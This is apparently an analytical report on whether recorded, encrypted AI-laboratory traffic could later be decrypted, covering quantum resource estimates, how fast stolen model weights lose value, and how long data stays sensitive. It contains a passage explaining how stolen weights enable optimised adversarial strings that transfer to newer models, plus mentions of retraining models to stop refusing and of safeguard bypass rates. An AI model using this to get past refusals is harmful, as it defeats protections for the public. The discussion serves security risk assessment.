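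Lasers can move neutral atoms during a calculation, so error-correction checks can link atoms that start far apart. This permits codes that store about three logical qubits in every ten physical ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine of 11,961 atoms that could break P-256, another widely used 256-bit curve. Cain, Xu and their colleagues are all affiliated with Oratomic, a company with an interest in this hardware.

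Their machine would take 264 days to run ninety million gates, because it performs them one after another at about a quarter of a second each. They assume that each round of checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than Google assumes. They expect a version with 26,000 atoms, running up to 130 gates at once, to take ten days. They call this estimate preliminary because it relies on a way of running operations in parallel that researchers have simulated for only about ten at a time.

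### What the machines of late 2026 can do

No existing machine comes close to running any of these attacks. The largest have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon*, and experiments have reached between tens and about a hundred logical qubits. Those logical qubits are also far less reliable than an attack would require.

The best reliability so far comes from Helios, a 98-qubit machine built by Quantinuum from charged atoms. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that in October 2026 its error-corrected memory failed about five times per million rounds of checks, against 772 for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests. Helios's errors fell about twelvefold with each increase in the code's distance. These results are for storing information, which is easier than computing with it. In a simple operation between two logical qubits, the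 error rate was about seven in 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

An attack on a 256-bit curve needs a much lower error rate than that. Multiplying 1,457 logical qubits by 39 million gates gives 57 billion opportunities for an error, so the error rate at each one must be well below one in 57 billion. If the twelvefold improvement continued, Helios's memory would reach that rate after about six more increases in distance. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could supply 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. At the same ratio, 1,200 logical qubits would take 360,000 physical ones, not counting those needed to make magic states. That is close to Google's figure despite the very different hardware, but machines like Quantinuum's run hundreds of times more slowly than superconducting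 ones.

Among the results reported here, IBM has run the longest calculations, using up to 70 logical qubits and 438 "hard operations". Okdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*, which reports these figures, notes that neither IBM nor its partner laboratory defines the term precisely. The US Department of Energy is running a competition whose goal is 100 logical qubits and 100,000 operations by the end of 2028. If a hard operation is roughly a Toffoli gate, breaking an elliptic curve would take twelve times as many logical qubits and about 400 times as many operations as that goal. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will do it in the 2020s.

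Neutral-atom computers are the closest to having enough qubits for an attack. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, though without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. The design by Cain and colleagues needs 11,961 atoms, about 24 times as many as those operations used. It also needs each round of checks to take one millisecond, whereas a round in the 500-atom experiment took several. Engineers have demonstrated many of the necessary parts separately, but an attack would need all of them to work together in one machine for months.

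### How many recordings one machine could open

Even when a suitable machine exists, it will open an archive gradually, because forward secrecy forces the attacker to solve each recorded key exchange separately. If a machine starts work on date *T*, takes time *t* per key, and has *k* − 1 other keys to break first, it opens the recording at *T* + *kt*. The waiting time *kt* falls in proportion to the number of machines.

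The published estimates of *t* differ widely. The table assumes that a single machine runs without stopping for repairs and that each attack succeeds in the stated time.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key | Keys per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1,095 |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Up to a week | 52 or more |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 116 |
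| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | About 4 |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 1 or 2 |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | 36 |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 |

If a quantum computer takes a week to break each key, its owner can decrypt only about 52 recorded sessions a year and must choose them carefully. The owner might choose a diplomatic cable or a file of model weights, but would not choose an ordinary person's email. The owner will also have other uses for the machine, such as forging signatures, which will leave less time for decrypting recordings.

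At 20 minutes per key, the choice of which recordings to decrypt matters much less. Suppose an AI company made one long transfer a day for ten years, and a collector recorded all 3,650 of them. A machine that needed ten days per key would take a century to decrypt them all, but the Google design would take 51 days. The company's less interesting transfers would be readable within weeks of the important ones. One machine still couldn't decrypt a whole country's traffic, because a billion sessions at 20 minutes each would take 38,000 years.

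An attacker can also save work by attacking several keys together. All X25519 users share the same curve and starting point G, so part of the calculation is the same for every key. Babbush and colleagues describe an earlier design by Litinski that derives nine keys in one run and shares the computationally intensive divisions between them. This reduces the work from about 200 million Toffoli gates for a single key to about 50 million per key, but it requires a much larger machine. The sessions in a batch do not need to have anything else in common, so an attacker could combine recordings from nine different companies.

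The way a company copies its files also affects how long they take to decrypt. Transfer software often splits a large file across many connections to send it faster. If 64 connections each carry part of a checkpoint, and each performs its own key exchange, the attacker has to break 64 keys to recover the whole file. That takes 21 months at ten days per key, or less than a day at 20 minutes per key. Splitting the file would hinder an attacker with an early, slow quantum computer, but it's no substitute for changing the encryption.

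The first machine able to break elliptic-curve encryption may therefore decrypt only a few selected recordings. For a secret that a foreign government badly wants, the break date is close to when that machine starts working. For other secrets it is later, and the delay depends mostly on whether the first machines use fast or slow hardware.

### Forecasts and doubts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, regularly asks quantum specialists how soon they expect a machine that can break RSA-2048 within a day. In its 2024 report, by Mosca and Piani, 32 experts put the chance of one within ten years at 19 to 34 percent on average, a range because they chose from bands of probability. They answered before Gidney lowered the estimate of how many qubits are needed to break RSA and before the 2026 estimates for elliptic curves, so these percentages are now probably too low. They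 also concern RSA, and a machine that could break only a 256-bit elliptic curve might arrive first.

Google aims to move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. When it announced the target in March 2026, it cited progress in quantum hardware and error correction, as well as falling estimates of what an attack requires. The target is a deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption, not a forecast that a code-breaking machine will exist by then. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports a proposed US timetable that would discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, because he prefers not to rely on progress being slow.

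The best-known sceptical paper is by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus, who in 2025 reproduced the published records for quantum factoring with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog that barked three times to give a factor of 15. They argued that experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor, or had done most of the calculation on an ordinary computer beforehand. One way to get an easy number is to multiply two primes that are almost equal. If the primes are *m* − *k* and *m* + *k*, their product is *m*² − *k*², and when *k* is small enough, taking the square root of the product and rounding up gives *m* immediately. This works for a number of any length, so a "2,048-bit record" of this kind is no evidence that anyone can break RSA.

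Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the factoring records, but quantum computers could still be making progress towards breaking encryption. A machine that makes one error per thousand operations can't factor any number large enough to be interesting unless it has error correction. Even then, breaking a modest key takes more than half as many logical qubits as breaking a full-sized one. Gidney counts 742 for 1,024-bit RSA and 1,399 for 2,048-bit RSA. The factoring record could therefore stay at trivial numbers for years and then rise very quickly. The number of logical qubits, and how many operations they complete without an error, would give earlier warning.

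Some people on the other side also exaggerate. Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part in the contest over point additions, told The Block that every published timeline must now come down because the resources needed had halved. But the saving was mostly in gates, and the number of logical qubits barely changed from Google's 1,200. A machine that took half the time per key would still have to be nearly as large. The contest therefore reduces the time needed to decrypt many recordings more than it brings forward the date when the first could be decrypted.

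Public evidence suggests that a quantum computer able to break a recorded key exchange is unlikely before 2030 but quite possible in the 2030s. That evidence may become less complete. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should now stop publishing the details of improved attacks, and a government that built such a machine to decrypt its archived recordings would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

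### The weaknesses found with AI models

The other route to the break date became much more prominent in the first week of December 2026. On 2 December the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint statement saying that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not identify the cryptography. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

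On the same day, the NSA described the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing together as a "significant threat". The two judgments are compatible, because a recording that attackers can't decrypt now could still be readable in 2032. The joint statement was about what attackers can do to the public's encryption now, while the NSA was advising the owners of national security systems, whose equipment and secrets have to last for decades.

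Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the agencies meant the mathematical weaknesses that the companies' researchers had found separately using unreleased models. The companies reported them to the government and consulted it on what to make public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers Anthropic had just published. British officials also distinguished the undisclosed discoveries from the published work, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

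The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. According to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appear to be continuing it. They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

Outsiders don't know enough to estimate a date from this. The weaknesses could expose recordings if they affect key establishment, but not if they affect only signatures, and the companies have not said which is the case. They also have not said whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit them. Weaknesses vary in severity, too. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a method that is a million times faster still takes about 2¹⁰⁸, which is far beyond any computer. Cryptographers would rightly call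 that a serious discovery, but it wouldn't decrypt any recordings, though a much larger improvement could decrypt many.

The discoveries still change how to estimate the break date. Until now an organisation could work mainly from the progress of quantum hardware, which is slow and fairly visible. The break date is when either a quantum computer or a mathematical advance first makes the recording readable. If the chance of the quantum computer by some year is *q*, the chance of the mathematical advance by then is *m*, and the two are independent, the chance that the recording is readable by that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*). If *q* is 25 percent and *m* is 10 percent, the result is 32.5 percent. Nobody outside the companies and the government has a sound basis for choosing *m*, but setting it at zero is harder to justify than it was a year ago.

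A mathematical attack that ran on ordinary computers would also remove the delays that protect recordings from a quantum attack. The attacker would not have to build a machine and could rent more computers to decrypt the queue of recordings faster. Several governments might acquire the ability at about the same time, and none would need to reveal it. Researchers at two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group may already have done so or may soon.

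The companies know the details, and both have brought their own move to post-quantum encryption forward by years. This suggests that they take the threat seriously, but it doesn't prove that a practical attack is near, because they would look foolish if they delayed after such an announcement. An organisation that still uses a classical key exchange can't find out whether that exchange is among those affected. It should keep the 2030s as its main estimate for when a quantum computer could decrypt its recordings, and allow for a smaller chance, of unknown size, that they become readable sooner.

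## How long model weights stay worth stealing

An attacker who records a transfer of model weights now and decrypts it in the mid-2030s will get a model about ten years old. Companies that sell security products tend to assume that such a model will still be valuable. *Can your AI infrastructure withstand quantum decryption* (Security Boulevard, 2026) argues that the value of a stolen model "doesn't expire", and *5 Essential Best Practices for AI Data Security in the Post-Quantum Era* (Security Boulevard, 2026) calls AI models "long-lived assets". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes a similar view.

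A file of model weights will do exactly the same thing in 2036 as it does in 2026, but a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best model available without stealing. That difference shrinks whenever somebody releases a better model, so weights lose most of their value to a thief about as fast as everyone else catches up.

### What a thief could do with the weights

One reason to steal a leading model's weights is commercial, since the thief avoids training costs that run to billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The thief still needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026 that anyone can download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A thief would also struggle to sell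 a famous stolen model openly, so the most likely buyer is a rival developer that would run it in private, perhaps to help train its own model.

Governments can use a strong model for military and intelligence work, such as breaking into foreign networks, sorting intercepted messages or looking for flaws in ciphers. An intelligence agency would pay a great deal for weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models. Newsit (2026) reports that both companies have since tightened security around their most powerful models. Stolen weights are worth having for an agency only if they outperform the best model it already has, which may be secret.

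Other thieves might want to misuse dangerous capabilities. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, and add filters to block them. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Criminals and terrorists would gain the most, but they are unlikely to own a quantum computer in the 2030s, so they would depend on a government to decrypt the recording and pass the weights on.

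The weights could also help someone attack the developer's later models. With a copy, an attacker can try millions of inputs without the developer noticing, and calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to produce forbidden output. Some inputs that work on the old model may also work on its successor. Weights can also contain fragments of private training data, which may stay sensitive much longer than the model stays useful.

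### How quickly free models catch up

For every use except attacking later models, the obvious alternative to stealing weights is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are only slightly better.

For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships had similar gaps at release, of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

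Other measurements mostly put the gap at three to ten months. The research group Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, according to its page *Open-weight models*, and at four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* gives the longest estimate, with a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate. Even ten months is short compared with the wait for a quantum computer that can break today's encryption.

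Cybersecurity matters more than the average, because it is where both spies and criminals would use a stolen model. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

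GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly a dangerous capability can stop being scarce. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find a software flaw and build a working attack on its own, and gave only selected defenders access. That summer, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within six to twelve months. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told the magazine that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating such attacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

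Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models like Mythos Preview had become available. They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and often warns about open-weight models, but outside tests support the conclusion. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had an advantage over users of open-weight models for about five months.

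One objection is that customers still pay for closed models although free ones are nearly as good. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. This shows that a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money, but the lead may not last, since those customers can switch to the newest model while the thief is left with an old one. Some customers are also paying for reliable service and support, which a thief doesn't get with the weights.

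### Falling prices and early retirement

Prices give a second way to measure the loss of value. Stolen weights save the thief only what it would cost to have another model do the same work, and that cost has been falling quickly.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The price of the highest scores on the science test fell fastest, by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest scores fell by a factor of only 1.7, halving about every 16 months. New abilities seem to get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly once they are common.

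Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found slower declines. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, and flagship prices showed no clear decline. But Du tracked prices by market tier, and the models in each tier improve over time. Flagship prices hold up because newer, better models keep replacing older ones. The weights a thief recorded belong to a single model, which soon drops out of the top tier, so the figures for a fixed level of performance are the better guide.

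Developers soon stop offering their own models. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, by aicentral, mentions that Anthropic retired two Claude models from its commercial service in June 2026, and warns customers that a laboratory may withdraw a model on 60 days' notice. A company may retire a model whose weights still have value because it wants the chips for a newer one. A thief with limited chips would face the same choice and would probably also favor the newer model.

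### Putting a number on the decline

A simple way to describe this loss is exponential decay, the same rule that radioactive material follows:

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

V₀ is what the weights are worth to the thief on the day of the recording, *t* is the time since then, and *h* is the half-life, the time the value takes to halve. The choice of half-life greatly affects the estimated value over the time a thief has to wait to decrypt a recording.

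| Half-life | Value left after 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |
| 1 year | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| 5 years | 87% | 57% | 25% |

Suppose a set of weights is worth $10 billion to a rival government today. If that value halves every six months, about $9,500 will be left after ten years, which would barely justify an hour on a quantum computer. If it halves every two years, about $310 million will be left, which would justify a major effort to decrypt the weights.

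Nobody has measured the half-life of stolen weights, but six months is a reasonable estimate for ordinary commercial use and for misuse. It fits the catch-up times and prices above, as well as the pace of progress in hacking. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A two-year half-life is a cautious choice because it is longer than any halving time that Du or Gundlach and colleagues found.

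The formula has two faults, which skew it in opposite directions. The first is that it never reaches zero, whereas a thief's advantage disappears once a free model is better at everything the thief wants to do. For commercial use, the formula therefore probably overstates the advantage left after several years.

A single half-life also hides any part of the value that declines slowly. Suppose 95 percent of the value has a half-life of six months and the remaining 5 percent has a half-life of five years. After ten years, the larger part has shrunk to about a millionth of the original total, while the smaller part is still worth 1.25 percent of it, so almost all the remaining value comes from a use that was minor at the start. If a recording may not be decrypted until the 2030s, a laboratory should therefore ask which use of its weights would lose value most slowly, even if that use is minor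 today.

### What GPT-4's weights would give a thief today

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was the strongest model the public could use. Suppose someone recorded a transfer of its weights that month and decrypts the recording in December 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be 3.6 terabytes, and storing it until then would have cost the thief less than $200.

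The stolen model would be nearly useless as a commercial product. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that the price of performance like GPT-4's fell in three years from about $20 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to $0.40 now. At that rate, the price halved about every 6.4 months. To make any money, the thief would have to run a very large model of an old design for less than 40 cents per million tokens. Anyone with enough hardware to try could instead run Kimi K3, which is free to download and far more capable.

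The opportunity to profit from GPT-4's weights ended long before the end of 2026. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o, a later and better model than GPT-4. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives DeepSeek V3 a combined score of 94.1 on four benchmarks and GPT-4o a score of 95.5. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025.

An intelligence agency would gain no more from old model weights than a company would. Lyptus found that the best models of early 2026 could complete hacking tasks that take an expert about three hours. If we extrapolate back using its published doubling times, the best model of early 2023 could complete only tasks that take an expert fifteen minutes or less. A criminal who wanted a model without effective safeguards could download GLM-5.3.

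A thief could also use GPT-4's weights to develop attacks on OpenAI's current models. OpenAI hasn't published how much those models have in common with GPT-4, but after so many generations it is probably very little. The thief could also study how OpenAI built GPT-4. Rivals badly wanted to know this in 2023, but they have since published the designs of better models.

After three years and nine months, the formula leaves 27 percent of the original value with a two-year half-life and 0.6 percent with a six-month one. The first figure is clearly too high for GPT-4, and even the second seems too high. But GPT-4 is only one example, from a period of very fast progress when several companies gave away models nearly as good as the leading ones.

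### If progress slowed or open releases stopped

A halt to progress would keep weights valuable for longer, but only if the developers who are behind stopped too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If closed models stopped improving and open models kept up that pace, the open models would catch up in about three months. A pause by American laboratories alone would therefore do little to prolong the value of their stolen weights to China.

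If governments enforced a worldwide halt to AI development for many years, the strongest models at the time would stay the strongest, and nobody could lawfully build a substitute. Their weights would then hold their value as the design of a nuclear weapon does, and a half-life of five years or more would make sense. There is no sign of such a halt so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, shows the best score on its capability index still rising by 14 points a year, nearly twice the average gap between open and closed models.

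Companies might also stop publishing weights, which is easier to imagine. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk found that companies are taking longer to release a model's weights after announcing it, and that Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, has turned to closed models. In July 2026, days after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Much of the industry quickly objected, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

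An end to open releases would matter most to thieves who have no other source of models. Criminals would have only the models they had already downloaded, so a newer stolen model would stay useful to them for much longer. But whoever decrypts a recording in the 2030s will probably be a government with a quantum computer, and the governments most likely to do so have AI companies in their own countries. China, for example, would still have Kimi and GLM if their developers stopped releasing them openly.

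The Chinese developers' progress could still depend on American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing this without permission. If distillation were the main reason they keep up, blocking it would widen the gap. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* instead attributes the Kimi K3 model to steady work on data, algorithms and training environments. It estimates the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine that people used to debate. Blocking distillation might add some months to the useful life of stolen weights, but it is unlikely to add a decade.

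### If the stolen model was never released

The catch-up times start from the day the public could first use a closed model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A spy who records a transfer inside a company's network may capture a model many months ahead of anything on sale, or one the company has decided never to sell.

The formula can allow for this with a delay. If the model stays ahead of everything else for a time *L*, its value holds steady until then and starts to fall afterwards:

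V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−(t−L)/h), for t greater than L

With a half-life of six months and a lead of two years, about 6 percent of the value is left after four years, sixteen times as much as without the lead. After ten years, only 0.0015 percent is left. A long lead therefore makes a large difference if the recording can be decrypted within a few years, but very little if decryption takes until the mid-2030s. Two years is a generous assumption, since other developers needed only months to catch up with Mythos Preview.

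Secrecy could make the lead longer, because rivals can't copy or distil a model that they can't use. A laboratory might also pull much further ahead if its models became good enough to improve themselves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, recently warned against letting models do so without human oversight, according to ProtoThema. A copy of such a model could be worth more than anything else a spy might steal. But the laboratory's next models would quickly overtake it, so a thief who had to wait years to decrypt the copy would get a model far behind the laboratory's latest.

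An unreleased model's discoveries may stay valuable for longer than the model itself. A method of breaking a widely used cipher is valuable until people stop using the cipher, even if every later model could find it too. An adversary who wants such discoveries would gain more from recording the researchers' messages and results than from recording a transfer of weights.

### If later models share the same weights

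Developers often build a new model from an existing base model. Training the base model on an enormous amount of text takes by far the most computation. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, write code and refuse dangerous requests. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training.

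Someone with the older weights would therefore have a model closely related to the newer one. To find an input that gets past the newer model's refusals, they could start with a forbidden request and add a string of characters. The weights let them calculate how each change to the string affects the chance that the older model will comply. They make the most promising change, repeat this thousands of times, and then try the finished string on the newer model. Without weights, they would have to send every attempt to the developer, which could notice the pattern and close the account.

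An attack developed on one model can work on another with different weights. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that attack strings found using small open-weight models often worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, so a stolen copy helps an attacker only as far as it resembles the target more closely than open-weight models do. That advantage is probably large while the developer keeps the same base model and much smaller afterwards. Developers also train new models against attacks that worked on old ones.

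This use of the weights lasts as long as the model family, which could span several releases but is unlikely to last ten years at a company in close competition with others. Weights stay useful for longer when an organisation installs a model and then leaves it alone. An army might put a model into equipment that stays in service for fifteen years, or a hospital might approve one version of a diagnostic system and avoid changing it. An adversary who decrypted those weights in 2035 could search for inputs that fool a system still in use. The weights' value stays high until the owner replaces the model, rather than halving every six months, so a developer that supplies such customers should protect them for the whole life of the equipment.

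### Stealing the weights directly

A government that wants a laboratory's weights can try to steal them without waiting for a quantum computer, by breaking into the laboratory's network, recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. The research organisation RAND (2024) described 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and estimated how likely each was to work for five kinds of attacker. RAND gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using a flaw in the software that runs the model, and the most capable state more than 80 percent.

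RAND also defined five levels of security, each designed to stop one of those kinds of attacker. Level one stops amateurs. Level three should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, level four against the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level five against the top-priority operations of the most capable agencies. Some measures needed for level five did not yet exist when RAND published the study.

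On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below it. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully meets level three. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Rosen's statement and Anthropic's make the ratings believable even without access to the assessments.

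Both companies say they are working on the problem. OpenAI says model security is one of its main priorities. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of computers for development. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

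For a state that can choose between the two methods, theft has a large advantage because it delivers the weights sooner. Suppose a break-in succeeds with probability *p*, while a recording is complete and becomes readable after *t* years with probability *q*. If the weights' value has a half-life of *h* years, the break-in yields more on average whenever *p* is greater than *q* × 2^(−t/h). If the recording is certain to become readable in eight years and the half-life is six months, theft is the better choice even if its chance of success is only one in 60,000. With a two-year half-life, theft needs about a 6 percent chance of success. A capable state attacking a company at level three probably has a much better chance than that.

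This comparison leaves out the risk of getting caught. A failed break-in may alert the laboratory and cause a diplomatic crisis, while a tap on a cable usually does neither. Storage is also so cheap that a government already tapping the right cable has little reason to discard the recording while its hackers try to steal a newer copy, so some collectors may well be storing weights. But if the weights have a short half-life, the recording will probably be worth very little by the time anyone can decrypt it.

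Better security inside the laboratories would make recording their encrypted traffic more attractive by comparison. If a company isolated its most important systems and controlled its staff and suppliers well enough to approach level five, the easiest way to steal the weights could be to record them passing between two data centres and decrypt them later. RAND's advice to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems helps against theft from inside the laboratory, and also against recording, because a company that makes fewer copies sends fewer of them over a cable.

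Recording could also beat theft if the wait for decryption is short. The reassuring figures for old weights depend on *t* being several years, which is realistic for a quantum computer but may not be for a mathematical attack. If an adversary finds a practical way to break the key exchange within a year of the recording, at least a quarter of the value remains even with a six-month half-life. If it already has one, it can read the weights on the day it records them, at full value and without entering the laboratory's network. For most model weights, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are therefore a better reason to replace the key exchange quickly than a quantum computer that may arrive in the 2030s.

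## How long training data, conversations and research secrets stay sensitive

Model weights lose value as developers release better models, but much of the other data an AI laboratory sends over networks doesn't age in this way. Disclosing someone's HIV diagnosis can do as much harm in 2036 as in 2026. The secrecy lifetime of a piece of information is how long its disclosure would still do harm. For a laboratory's traffic, it ranges from zero to more than a century.

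| What the laboratory sends | Secrecy lifetime | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | None | It was never secret |
| Licensed and purchased data | None if published, otherwise up to about ten years | Publication or newer data |
| Access token replaced daily | One day | Expiry |
| Password or permanent access key | Until someone changes it | Replacement |
| Key that decrypts stored files | As long as the files | The files becoming harmless |
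| Source code | Two to ten years | Rewriting |
| Training methods and research notes | One to five years for most | Rediscovery or publication |
| User conversations | From none to a lifetime or more | Depends on the content |
| Medical records | The patient's life plus 50 years | US health-privacy law |
| Classified government data | Usually 10 to 25 years, sometimes 50 to 75 or more | Declassification |

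The periods for medical and classified records follow US rules, and the others are estimates.

### Web pages, licensed data and code

A finished training set can be secret even if every page in it is public, because it shows which pages the laboratory kept, how it filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. Rivals would like to know all of this, and it stays sensitive for about as long as other training methods do. An adversary gains nothing by decrypting a copy of the public pages alone, since anyone can download them.

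Much licensed data is also available to anyone who pays for it. A thief who decrypts a newspaper's archive in 2036 gets little that a subscription would not have provided. Copyright on the articles will last much longer, but it restricts copying and does not make the text secret.

Laboratories buy some data that has never been published, such as problems and worked solutions commissioned from experts. These are useful to a rival only while they can still improve its models, so they probably lose value almost as fast as the models do. A laboratory that buys a company's customer-support logs should treat them as personal records. A supplier's contract may also require secrecy for longer than the data has commercial value.

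A thief can copy stolen source code or search it for flaws that would help in a break-in. The stolen code becomes less useful for both as engineers rewrite the software, which may take only a year or two if it is experimental. Code in the underlying systems changes more slowly. For example, the Shellshock flaw entered Bash, a program that runs commands on many servers, in 1989, and nobody reported it until 2014. It is sensible to assume that the code controlling a laboratory's networks and storage stays sensitive for ten years.

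### Tokens, passwords and keys

When someone logs in, the server usually gives their software an access token, a string of characters that the software sends with each later request to show that it has permission. The token travels inside the encrypted connection, so a collector can record it in encrypted form. If the server stops accepting each token after 24 hours, someone who decrypts the recording in 2036 will recover a token that expired ten years earlier and is worthless because it contains no information beyond the expired permission.

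An expiry date protects a login credential only if the server enforces it. Companies often create permanent access keys for automated programs and then forget about them. If a key from 2026 still worked in 2036, an attacker who decrypted it could log in. An old password can also help an attacker after it has been replaced, because people reuse passwords elsewhere or change only the last digit. Tristan Shortland of the IT company Infinity Group says in ITPro's *Quantum threats* that passwords and payment details are usually not the biggest concern, which is right for organisations that replace them regularly.

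Replacing tokens daily doesn't protect them against fast decryption. If an adversary had a quantum computer that broke a key in 20 minutes, or an equally quick mathematical attack, a token would still be valid for most of the day.

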